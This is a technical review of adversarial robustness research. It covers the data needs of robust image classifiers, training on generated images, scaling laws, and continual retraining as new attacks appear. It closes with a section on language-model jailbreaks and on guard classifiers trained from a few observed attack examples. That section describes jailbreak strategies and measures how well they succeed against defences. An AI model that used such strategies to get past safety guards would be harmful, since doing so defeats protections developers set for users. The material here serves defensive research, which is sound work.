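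The gap comes from estimation errors in $w$, which are about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. Random noise in a test input mostly cancels across the coordinates, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin of any linear model by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. When estimation errors dominate, this reduction is about $\epsilon\,d\,\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, while the average margin of a benign input is about $d$. The average margin therefore stays positive under attack when $n$ exceeds roughly $\frac{2}{\pi}\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ if $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$.

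In an invented case with 10,000 coordinates, class means of $\pm 1$, $\sigma = 6$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, a classifier trained on one example has a benign error of about 0.3% and a robust error of about 70%. With ten examples, the robust error is below 0.01%.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$, which is nearly true of MNIST pixels. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate does not. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

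Most of the additional examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues prove that in the same Gaussian model, the number of labels that suffices for ordinary accuracy also suffices for robust accuracy, if the learner has enough unlabelled inputs. Only about 58% of the pseudo-labels have to be correct in the proof, because wrong labels shorten the average vector without changing its expected direction, and the noise shrinks as inputs accumulate. Irrelevant inputs increase the data requirement more. If only half the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the proof requires twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many in total.

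### Unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used a classifier to select 50,000 images for each class and excluded any that were close to a test image. Using 100,000 images instead of 500,000 gave roughly half the improvement in robustness. Robustness improved noticeably even when half of the unlabelled images were random ones from the collection.

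They tested how much labels matter on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with 531,000 extra labelled training images. Accuracy under PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255 was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with their labels removed and 86.4% with the true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images provided over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

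The choice of test attack mattered here too. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack on 1000 CIFAR-10 test images, Carmon and colleagues' network was 64.9% accurate, and the TRADES network trained without the photographs was 65.0% accurate. PGD had reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 55.4%, so this Carlini-Wagner attack was a much weaker test. A valuation based on it alone would have assigned no value to half a million useful images.

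### Generated images

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the outside photographs with images from generative models trained only on CIFAR-10. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then used them alongside the originals for adversarial training. The best source was DDPM, an early diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. A million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-70-16, a large image network, from 57.1% to 63.6%. Using 100 million images and longer training raised it to 66.1%.

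The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers any procedure that turns $n$ examples into a classifier, including one that first trains a generator on them. If a dataset has too few examples for robust classification, generated images therefore can't make up the shortage. Their success on CIFAR-10 shows that earlier training methods had not achieved all the robustness that its 50,000 images could support.

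Even crude generated images can improve robustness slightly. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images. Training with four original images for every generated one raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was 0.39 points. Their explanation assumes a network of unlimited capacity and three idealised conditions: the labelling classifier is accurate on realistic images, the generator doesn't produce images that are adversarial to that classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of being generated. For a network of limited capacity, the generated distribution must match the real one more closely.

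More realistic generated images did not always make networks more robust. FID, the usual measure of realism, compares the features of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 versus 3.15), but training with its images gave 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7% for DDPM. StyleGAN2's samples were less evenly spread among the training and test images, a slight sign of memorisation.

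*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model, EDM. With 50 million generated images, WRN-70-16 reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The smaller WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% with one million EDM images, almost exactly what Gowal and colleagues had achieved on the same architecture with 100 million DDPM images.

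Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping training fixed at 400 epochs. The table shows WRN-28-10's percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 10 million | 64.2 | 64.3 |
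| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

The extra images removed robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains after 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity, but the fixed training length must also contribute. Each epoch contained 50,000 images, 35,000 of them generated, so the whole run used at most 14 million of the 50 million generated images.

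Longer training makes better use of a large set of generated images. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. The value of extra images therefore depends on how much compute the developer has for training on them.

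The improvements are smaller on harder datasets. On ImageNet, DDPM images raised Gowal and colleagues' robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3%, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Other uses of data and diffusion models may also help. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that larger training sets lowered both benign and robust test error in transformers, a newer network design. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from aligning a classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model, in addition to training on its images.

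### Scaling laws and current scores

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. With few exceptions, training used each image only once. They then fitted the test loss to

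$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality.

The better the generated images, the more of them a developer should add as compute grows. Under a simpler fit to the best training runs, a developer with ten times the compute and images from the worst generator (FID 35.5) should make the network 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as many images. With a much better generator (FID 1.76), the network should be 3.6 times larger, with 2.7 times as many images.

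Bartoldson and colleagues used these laws to choose the network and dataset sizes, and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table lists this result with earlier ones for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Study | Date | Extra images | Benign accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | May 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7 | 62.5 (PGD) |
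| Gowal and colleagues | October 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 (AutoAttack and another attack) |
| Wang and colleagues | February 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 (AutoAttack) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | April 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 (AutoAttack) |

The networks also grew, so the rows don't isolate the effect of data. The cleanest comparison is between two WRN-70-16 networks, which reached 57.1% without extra images and 70.7% with 50 million from EDM, although the second also trained for much longer.

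*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, more than two years after the network was published. For ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255, *VanillaBench* (July 2026) lists a network with 62.1% robust and 78.8% benign accuracy. It also finds that robust CIFAR-10 networks are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on benign images than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

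Scaling alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap to human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching humans would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Training their best network took over $10^{21}$ operations. An extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude could be badly wrong, but even a large error would leave the required compute impractical. The attacks used in training account for part of it, since ten PGD steps make each update take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

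### When too few examples make adversarial training harmful

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a less robust model than ordinary training, even when the training and test attacks match. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions $d$. One coordinate, $y\,r/2$, determines the label, and the other $d-1$ are random noise. The attack can move only the informative coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so the correct label never changes.

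Training looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin around the training examples. In high dimensions, the noise coordinates of a few examples are far apart, so the learner can use them to separate the classes. Training against shifts of up to $\epsilon$ has the same effect as moving every example towards the true boundary by that amount, which makes the informative coordinate look less useful. The ratio of its weight to the total weight on the noise is

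$$\frac{r - 2\epsilon}{2\tilde\gamma},$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is close to $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ for noise of unit variance.

For example, let $r = 12$, $\epsilon = 5$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $n = 50$. Ordinary training gives a benign error of about 0.5% and a robust error of 34%. Adversarial training reduces the share of predictions that change under attack from 34% to 25%, but it raises the benign error to 34% and the robust error to 47%. This happens because the new classifier relies less on the attacked coordinate, which is the only one that carries information.

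Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in images with three attacks that hide information about the object: small black masks on CIFAR-10, and motion blur and lighting changes on photographs of birds. With the lighting attack, adversarial training reduced robust accuracy with fewer than 200 training images and improved it with more. With motion blur, it hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the result worse, whereas a more thorough search helps when FGSM training collapses.

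These conditions are narrow. The theorem requires an attack that concentrates on the true signal, which ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks on photographs generally don't do, and the experiments use very small datasets. The result still matters for valuation because the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. On a test with masks or blur, attack-matched examples could receive low or negative credit from small subsets even if they help a model trained on the full dataset.

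### Perturbation types that training did not use

The scores above mostly come from networks trained and tested under the same limit. Wang and colleagues also report 84.9% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks, but they trained a separate network for that test. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks as well as $\ell_\infty$ ones, and claims that this exposes failures that testing with a single norm misses. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, extra synthetic images did little to improve the worst score.

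Carmon and colleagues do show one gain in guaranteed accuracy that holds across norms. They trained networks on images with random noise and classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. They could then prove that no $\ell_2$ change below a certain size would alter the result. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 colour values, so an $\ell_\infty$ change of 2/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.435, and a guarantee at that size covers both. Adding unlabelled photographs raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. The guarantee carries over because the $\ell_2$ limit includes all of these $\ell_\infty$ changes, so it doesn't extend to elastic distortions or colour shifts.

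Larger networks may resist a wider range of changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average success rate of random perturbations, masks and common corruptions by about 13 percentage points. But most of these changes don't come from a search for inputs that fool the network under test, so the result is little evidence of how well larger networks resist an attacker who runs such a search.

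Benign images have a practical advantage over stored adversarial examples when a new perturbation type appears. Developers can apply the new attack to the same benign images, whereas a stored example contains only the old attack's change.

### Invalid images and the ceiling

Some errors remain because an attack within the limit can change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions. The researchers classed 727 of these images as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, and in the rest no object was clear.

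If people correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted limit for networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence that invalid images cause the limit. The evidence is fairly weak because all three people belonged to the research team and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. They also mislabelled at least a tenth of the same 2629 images before any attack, so some of their errors occurred because the photographs were tiny and ambiguous, not because the attack had damaged them.

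Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, which leaves a gap of 17 percentage points on images that people can recognise. The set of invalid images may change as networks improve, because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce images that fool people more easily.

Invalid images, whose labels no longer fit them, affect the value of training data in two ways. In a test set, a model gets credit for giving the wrong label. In training, an attack can turn a benign image into a picture of another class while keeping the old label, and Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this happens. A correctly labelled photograph added to the training set can therefore still produce a misleading adversarial example.

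## Retraining as new attacks arrive one after another

Developers rarely know every attack in advance. When someone discovers a new one after the model is in use, the developer has to update the model without losing its resistance to earlier attacks. The value of examples made with an old attack then depends on how much of that resistance the model keeps after training on the new one.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named this problem continual adaptive robustness. They argued that a defence should include a quick way to update the model, because no single model is likely to withstand every future attack.

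### Two loss tolerances and a grace period

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a simplified definition. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the developer knows at time $t$. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_t, t)$ be the average loss of the current model $h_t$ when an attacker can pick the worst attack in $K(t)$ for each input. The defence succeeds if, at all times,

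$$\mathcal{L}(h_t, t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if an attack joined } K(t) \text{ less than } \Delta t \text{ ago,} \\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\delta_{\text{known}} < \delta_{\text{unknown}}$. The developer therefore has a grace period of $\Delta t$ to recover from each new attack, but even during that period the old model must offer some protection.

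The 2024 definition also requires good accuracy on benign inputs at all times, and it includes separate lists of the attacks known to the attacker and to the defender. An attack published in a paper goes on both lists, while one that an attacker discovers privately goes only on the attacker's.

Retraining from scratch on all known attacks would need a long grace period, and never updating the model would need high tolerances. Dai and colleagues study a compromise they call continual robust training, which starts with ordinary adversarial training on the first attack and adds a short round of fine-tuning for each new one.

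### Forgetting on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, they trained a WRN-28-10 network for 100 epochs on $\ell_2$ attacks, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs each time a new attack arrived. The new attacks were, in order, StAdv, which moves pixels; an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a limit of 8/255; and Recolor, which shifts colours. The table shows percentage accuracy when each update used only the newest attack. The last column gives the union accuracy under all the attacks introduced so far.

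| Latest training attack | Benign | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolor | Union so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
| Recolor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the network's $\ell_2$ accuracy by 24 points, and fine-tuning on $\ell_\infty$ then removed most of its gains against StAdv. Its final union accuracy was barely higher than the original $\ell_2$ network's 1.24% on the same four attacks.

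The early loss of $\ell_2$ robustness was largely forgetting, which training on the old attack can prevent. A conflict between $\ell_2$ and StAdv robustness doesn't explain it, because when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the network on both attacks, using whichever was worse for each image, it reached 57.07% on $\ell_2$ and 58.67% on StAdv, both higher than when it trained on only the newest attack.

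### What the old attacks' examples are worth

Replay means including old attacks in later training. Here, the developer replays an attack by rerunning it on the training images against the current weights, without needing to store old adversarial examples. Of the two versions tested, the one that uses less compute is adapted from a method by Croce and Hein. It picks one known attack for each batch, favouring attacks that currently cause high loss. The other, worst-case replay, applies the maximum objective to all known attacks.

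The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using sampled replay instead of only the newest attack.

| Newest attack | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolor | Union so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | +12.4 | −0.2 | +8.3 | +9.1 | +7.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | −3.2 | +36.9 | −8.3 | −0.9 | +21.0 |
| Recolor | +2.3 | +40.9 | +6.4 | −1.0 | +27.0 |

Old examples can become more valuable after a new attack arrives, because training on the new attack destroys the robustness they support. But this depends on which attack is new. Training on $\ell_\infty$ alone restored $\ell_2$ accuracy from 45.45% to 70.53%, so replaying $\ell_2$ examples at that point could add little, whereas no other attack's examples could replace StAdv examples in this way.

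With the number of epochs fixed, replaying old attacks also leaves fewer batches for the new one, which probably explains much of the 8.3-point loss against $\ell_\infty$.

These differences accumulate because each strategy continued from its own previous network, so they don't give a separate value for each old attack. Computing exact Shapley values for replaying $\ell_2$, StAdv and $\ell_\infty$ when Recolor arrives would require eight fine-tuning runs from the same starting network, one for each subset of the three attacks. At two to three hours per run, this would take about a day.

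### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues looked for a way to preserve robustness without relying entirely on replay. They prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is small if neither attack moves the model's logits far.

Write $h(x)$ for the vector of logits and $C(x)$ for the set of inputs that an attack can reach from $x$. The furthest that the attack can move the logits is

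$$d_C(x) = \max_{u \in C(x)} \|h(u) - h(x)\|_2.$$

Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ belong to the two attacks. The loss must lie between 0 and $M_2$ and change by at most $M_1$ times any change in the logits. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$ over $n$ random inputs, the loss gap $\mathcal{L}_1(h) - \mathcal{L}_2(h)$ is at most

$$\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(d_{C_1}(x_i) + d_{C_2}(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

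In the proof, the two attacks turn one image into two altered inputs, whose losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each altered input's logits to the benign image's logits. The last term of the bound covers the error from averaging over a finite sample, and is about $0.014\,M_2$ with 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence. The same expression also bounds the gap between the union loss and the benign loss.

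This motivates adding a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m d_C(x_i),$$

where $C$ belongs to the attack in use and $m$ is the number of training examples. It resembles the penalty in TRADES, but measures Euclidean distance between logits instead of the divergence between predicted probabilities. To save time, the experiments approximated the maximum with a single gradient step.

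The theorem gives the penalty only limited support. The bound contains a term for each attack, and initial training can reduce only the term for the attack known at that point. The proof doesn't guarantee that the logits will also move less under an undiscovered attack. A small gap doesn't imply a low loss either, since a model that gives every input the same logits has no gap but is useless as a classifier.

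The theorem also has two conditions that neither loss fully satisfies. Cross-entropy, the loss used in training, has no upper limit, and the 0-1 loss, which determines accuracy, jumps when a prediction flips. The proof treats the model as fixed before the inputs are sampled, which isn't true of the training images used to compute the penalty. Dai and colleagues also point out that the theorem compares two attacks on one model, rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, which is when forgetting happens.

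They also tested the relationship by fine-tuning $\ell_2$-trained networks on StAdv with replay. The loss gap and the logit distances rose together over 25 epochs, and both stayed lower with the penalty. The union loss fell during fine-tuning with the penalty but rose without it.

### Replay and the penalty together

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results after all four attacks. The total hours add up the initial training and the three updates.

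| Training | Benign (%) | StAdv (%) | Union (%) | Last update (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.41 | 3.93 | 2.49 | 3.11 | 16.14 |
| Newest attack only, penalty | 90.45 | 25.77 | 19.20 | 4.24 | 27.91 |
| Sampled replay | 86.64 | 44.81 | 29.44 | 2.34 | 15.69 |
| Sampled replay, penalty | 87.62 | 58.50 | 34.92 | 3.35 | 26.86 |
| Worst-case replay | 83.64 | 57.53 | 36.02 | 8.45 | 26.75 |
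| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.32 | 47.82 | 30.76 | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 84.30 | 52.30 | 37.44 | 61.09 | 61.09 |

Replay and the penalty partly substitute for each other. Replay adds 27.0 points of union accuracy without the penalty but 15.7 with it. Of the 32.4 points that the two add together, the Shapley formula attributes 21.3 to replay and 11.1 to the penalty.

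After the $\ell_\infty$ update, replay had a slightly negative value for a network trained with the penalty. Its union accuracy on the three attacks so far was 36.66% with newest-only training and 35.68% with sampled replay. Dropping replay because of this result would have been a mistake, since newest-only training on Recolor at the next step cut union accuracy to 19.20%.

Sampled replay with the penalty came within 2.5 points of the best result from training from scratch, in less than half the time. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs instead of 10 narrowed the difference to 0.6 points. With 10 epochs, applying a stronger penalty to the layer before the logits brought union accuracy to 37.15%, but benign accuracy fell to 83.94%.

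The time comparison is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 55.54 hours instead of 61.09 for the worst-case training from scratch, and 11.15 hours instead of 17.17 for the initial training with the penalty. The hours for training from scratch also cover only the epochs up to the best checkpoint. On the other hand, a developer who retrained from scratch whenever an attack arrived would also spend time on the earlier rounds, for a total of about 167 hours by the second table's figures.

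Worst-case replay without the penalty ended with higher union accuracy than sampled replay with it, in almost the same total time. The penalty offers protection before each update and makes the update faster, and both count under the definition of continual adaptive robustness. Suppose a developer measures loss as union error and sets very lenient tolerances, invented here for illustration, of 66% for known attacks and 85% during a four-hour grace period. Sampled replay with the penalty meets them throughout. Worst-case replay without it fails as soon as StAdv arrives, because the $\ell_2$-trained network misclassifies 98% of StAdv images, and its later updates take 5.62 and 8.45 hours, longer than the grace period.

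### Protection against StAdv without StAdv examples

The penalty's most striking effect came before any fine-tuning. With $\lambda = 1$, initial training on $\ell_2$ examples alone produced 48.23% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 2.08% without the penalty. Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks hardly changed, and benign accuracy fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone reached only 54.50%, so if the result is sound, changing the loss function produced most of the gain that would have been expected from training on StAdv examples.

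A separate set of $\ell_2$-trained networks showed a much smaller gain. StAdv accuracy rose from 0.79% without the penalty to 4.29% at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 17.44% at $\lambda = 0.5$. The weaker penalty may account for most of the difference from 48.23%, but the StAdv tests may also have differed. For $\ell_\infty$ training, two tables list a penalised network with the same benign accuracy (83.18%) and nearly the same $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, but its StAdv accuracy is 34.78% in one and 19.50% in the other. If these are the same network, the test that gave 34.78% was considerably weaker.

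Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack for the norm-limited attacks in their main results, but only a 20-step gradient search for StAdv and Recolor. GAIRAT's apparent gains disappeared under stronger tests, so the StAdv figures need confirmation from a longer search and from a spatial attack that doesn't use gradients.

With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$, the network averaged 48.92% accuracy across twelve perturbation types, compared with 44.25% without it, but its union accuracy was still only 5.94%.

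Random noise can also replace the gradient step in the penalty, which saves computation. With uniform noise, an $\ell_2$-trained network reached 26.22% accuracy under StAdv, though its $\ell_2$ accuracy dropped by over three points. During fine-tuning, noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs of old and new attacks, while the gradient-based penalty usually raised it, by up to 8.66 points, but somewhat lowered benign accuracy.

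### Other datasets and another order of attacks

Dai and colleagues repeated the sequence on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried the order $\ell_\infty$, StAdv, Recolor, $\ell_2$. The table gives the final union accuracy in percent, with 10 epochs for each update.

| Dataset and first attack | Newest only | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, penalty | Worst-case replay | From scratch, worst attack |
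|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 2.49 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 15.78 | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_2$ | 22.55 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 50.29 | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 1.42 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 9.92 | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

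Sampled replay added 27 points in the first row and almost none in the fourth. The ImageNette network trained on $\ell_\infty$ already had 50.32% union accuracy on all four attacks before training on the other three, so replay had little forgetting to prevent. The three updates with sampled replay raised that accuracy by only 0.2 points.

On CIFAR-10, the order of attacks mattered more than the penalty. Starting with $\ell_\infty$ instead of $\ell_2$ raised the result of sampled replay by 7.8 points, while the penalty added 5.5 points in one order and 1.0 in the other. This supports the warning in Dai and colleagues' 2024 paper that a benchmark with one fixed sequence could favour methods that happen to suit that sequence. The developer can choose the first attack, but mostly nobody can control the order in which later attacks are discovered.

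On CIFAR-100, the penalty made sampled replay worse when the $\ell_2$ attack came first and had almost no effect in the other order. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve on that dataset. They also say that networks may need more capacity as the number of attacks grows, and leave open whether fine-tuning or training from scratch is better in general. Their tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a point or so are unreliable.

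### Storing old attacks in compressed form

Replay of this kind requires the original training images and working code for every old attack. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) describes two earlier methods that try to do without one or the other. AIR uses data augmentation to create substitutes for past examples, and SSEAT keeps a buffer of real ones, which takes up space and can raise privacy concerns.

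The DDeR method stores only the mean and covariance of the image features from each earlier attack. It adds small trainable modules, called experts, to a frozen image model. For each new attack, DDeR adds a router that controls how the experts are combined, and a separate sentinel network selects a router for each input. To train the sentinel on old attacks, DDeR samples artificial features $\mu_k + L_k z$, where $\mu_k$ is the stored mean for attack $k$, $L_k L_k^\top$ is the stored covariance and $z$ is Gaussian noise.

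Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and DeepFool attacks in turn. The stored statistics improved accuracy on these attacks by 2.1 to 4.7 points, some evidence that a summary of old examples can retain part of their value. DDeR's final accuracy was 67.38% under PGD and 68.49% under AutoAttack, about 9 to 10 points higher than SSEAT's.

The absolute figures are hard to believe as white-box results. The PGD limit was 8/255, yet the ImageNet network with 62.1% robust accuracy in the previous section was tested at half that limit. SSEAT's accuracy was also lower under FGSM (56.84%) than under PGD (57.36%), although an iterative attack should do more damage than a single step. Both oddities would make sense if the test images had been generated once, against a different network, in which case the experiment measures resistance to transferred examples.

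In DDeR's experiment on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, the reported union accuracy equals the $\ell_1$ accuracy to two decimal places for all seven methods compared. That would mean every image that withstood the $\ell_1$ attack also withstood the other two, which is unlikely for seven methods. The reported union accuracy may instead be the lowest of the three accuracies. The main experiments also don't include an attack designed to make the sentinel choose the wrong router.

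*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) studies a related problem, in which new classes arrive instead of new attacks. It reports that adversarial training speeds up the forgetting of old classes. Its method selects past examples for replay partly by how robust they are.

### When the developer has only a few examples

A developer with the code for a new attack can generate as many examples as needed, so a recorded example of that attack has little value. Recorded examples are more valuable when the developer knows the attack only from inputs sent to the deployed model. Dai and colleagues call recovery from such attacks adversarial resilience, and treat continual adaptive robustness as a simplified version of it.

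There may be very few recorded inputs, and they come without correct labels or benign originals. An attacker who knows that the developer retrains on test inputs can also submit misleading inputs to damage the next model. Dai and colleagues suggest detecting suspicious inputs and asking people to label a few, or using a generative model to approximate the benign originals, but the detector or generator would also have to withstand attacks.

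In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by assuming that only a few adversarial examples are available at each stage. They note that earlier continual methods often assume many are available. Each recorded example is more valuable when there are few, but it was made to fool the old model and may have little effect on the new one. Unless the developer can reconstruct the attack from the recorded examples, training on them gives no assurance that the updated model will withstand a new search for adversarial inputs.

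## Language-model defences trained on examples of known attacks

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as help with making a weapon. A single recorded example of a text jailbreak can be enough to reconstruct the attack, because a language model can write many more like it.

### How text attacks differ from image attacks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. FGSM and PGD shift pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but an attacker can only swap one token for another, so these methods don't apply directly to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that automated search over text is so inefficient that the strongest attacks still come from people.

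Norm limits, which keep an image's correct label the same, also have no purpose for text. A harmful response is harmful whatever the input looks like, so the attacker may write anything. The closest thing to an attack algorithm is a strategy, which is a way of framing or disguising a request that works for many requests. The argument that PGD training carries over to other algorithms depends on a set of allowed changes, so it has no counterpart for text.

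Success is also harder to define. Most studies use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts the judge counts as successful, and the refusal rate on harmless requests. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence resembling the judge can score almost perfectly while missing attacks, because the judge misses the same ones.

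The defence may be a separate classifier that reads the request, the response or both, and blocks anything it labels harmful. This makes the problem one of classification again, and the developer can retrain the classifier without changing the language model it protects.

### One example of each strategy

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a developer gets from a few observed attacks. They ran six known jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller models, each guarded by Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens requests. For each strategy they built a training set, a matched test set and an unmatched test set. The unmatched set used a variant of the strategy that the defence had not seen. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set.

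Five defences received as little as one example of each attack strategy. A language model first expanded the examples by summarising the strategy and writing similar attacks for other harmful requests, with 1000 attempts per strategy. The strongest defence fine-tuned the guard on these attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.

With one observed example per strategy, this defence reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on the matched tests and 93.6% on the unmatched ones. This left 0.4% of the original attack success on the matched tests and 6.4% on the unmatched ones, a 16-fold difference. If an attacker can keep trying, this ratio is more relevant than the six-percentage-point difference between the reductions.

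Several of the variants add a further disguise to the original strategy, so they may be harder to detect whatever the training data, and this may explain part of the difference. To separate this effect from that of matching, researchers would have to train a guard on the variants and test it on both the variants and the original strategies. The unmatched tests also used variants of strategies that the guard was trained on, so they don't show how well it would detect an entirely new strategy.

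The premium also depended on the defence. In one of the other defences, a language model wrote text-matching patterns to catch the attacks. When written from one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of matched attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the fine-tuned guard did.

Much of the protection came from the generated attacks. As a control, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples until the training set was as large as the one with generated attacks. The fine-tuned guard then had an average attack success rate of 12% over both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on generated attacks. Using the strongest generator instead of the weakest lowered the rate by about 40%, although the rate did not fall steadily as the generators got stronger.

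Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues point out that this is partly because the harmless training requests came from WildChat, the same collection of user queries they used to measure refusals, while the original guard had probably not been trained on it. Benign data, like attack data, can therefore be valued more highly because it matches the test data.

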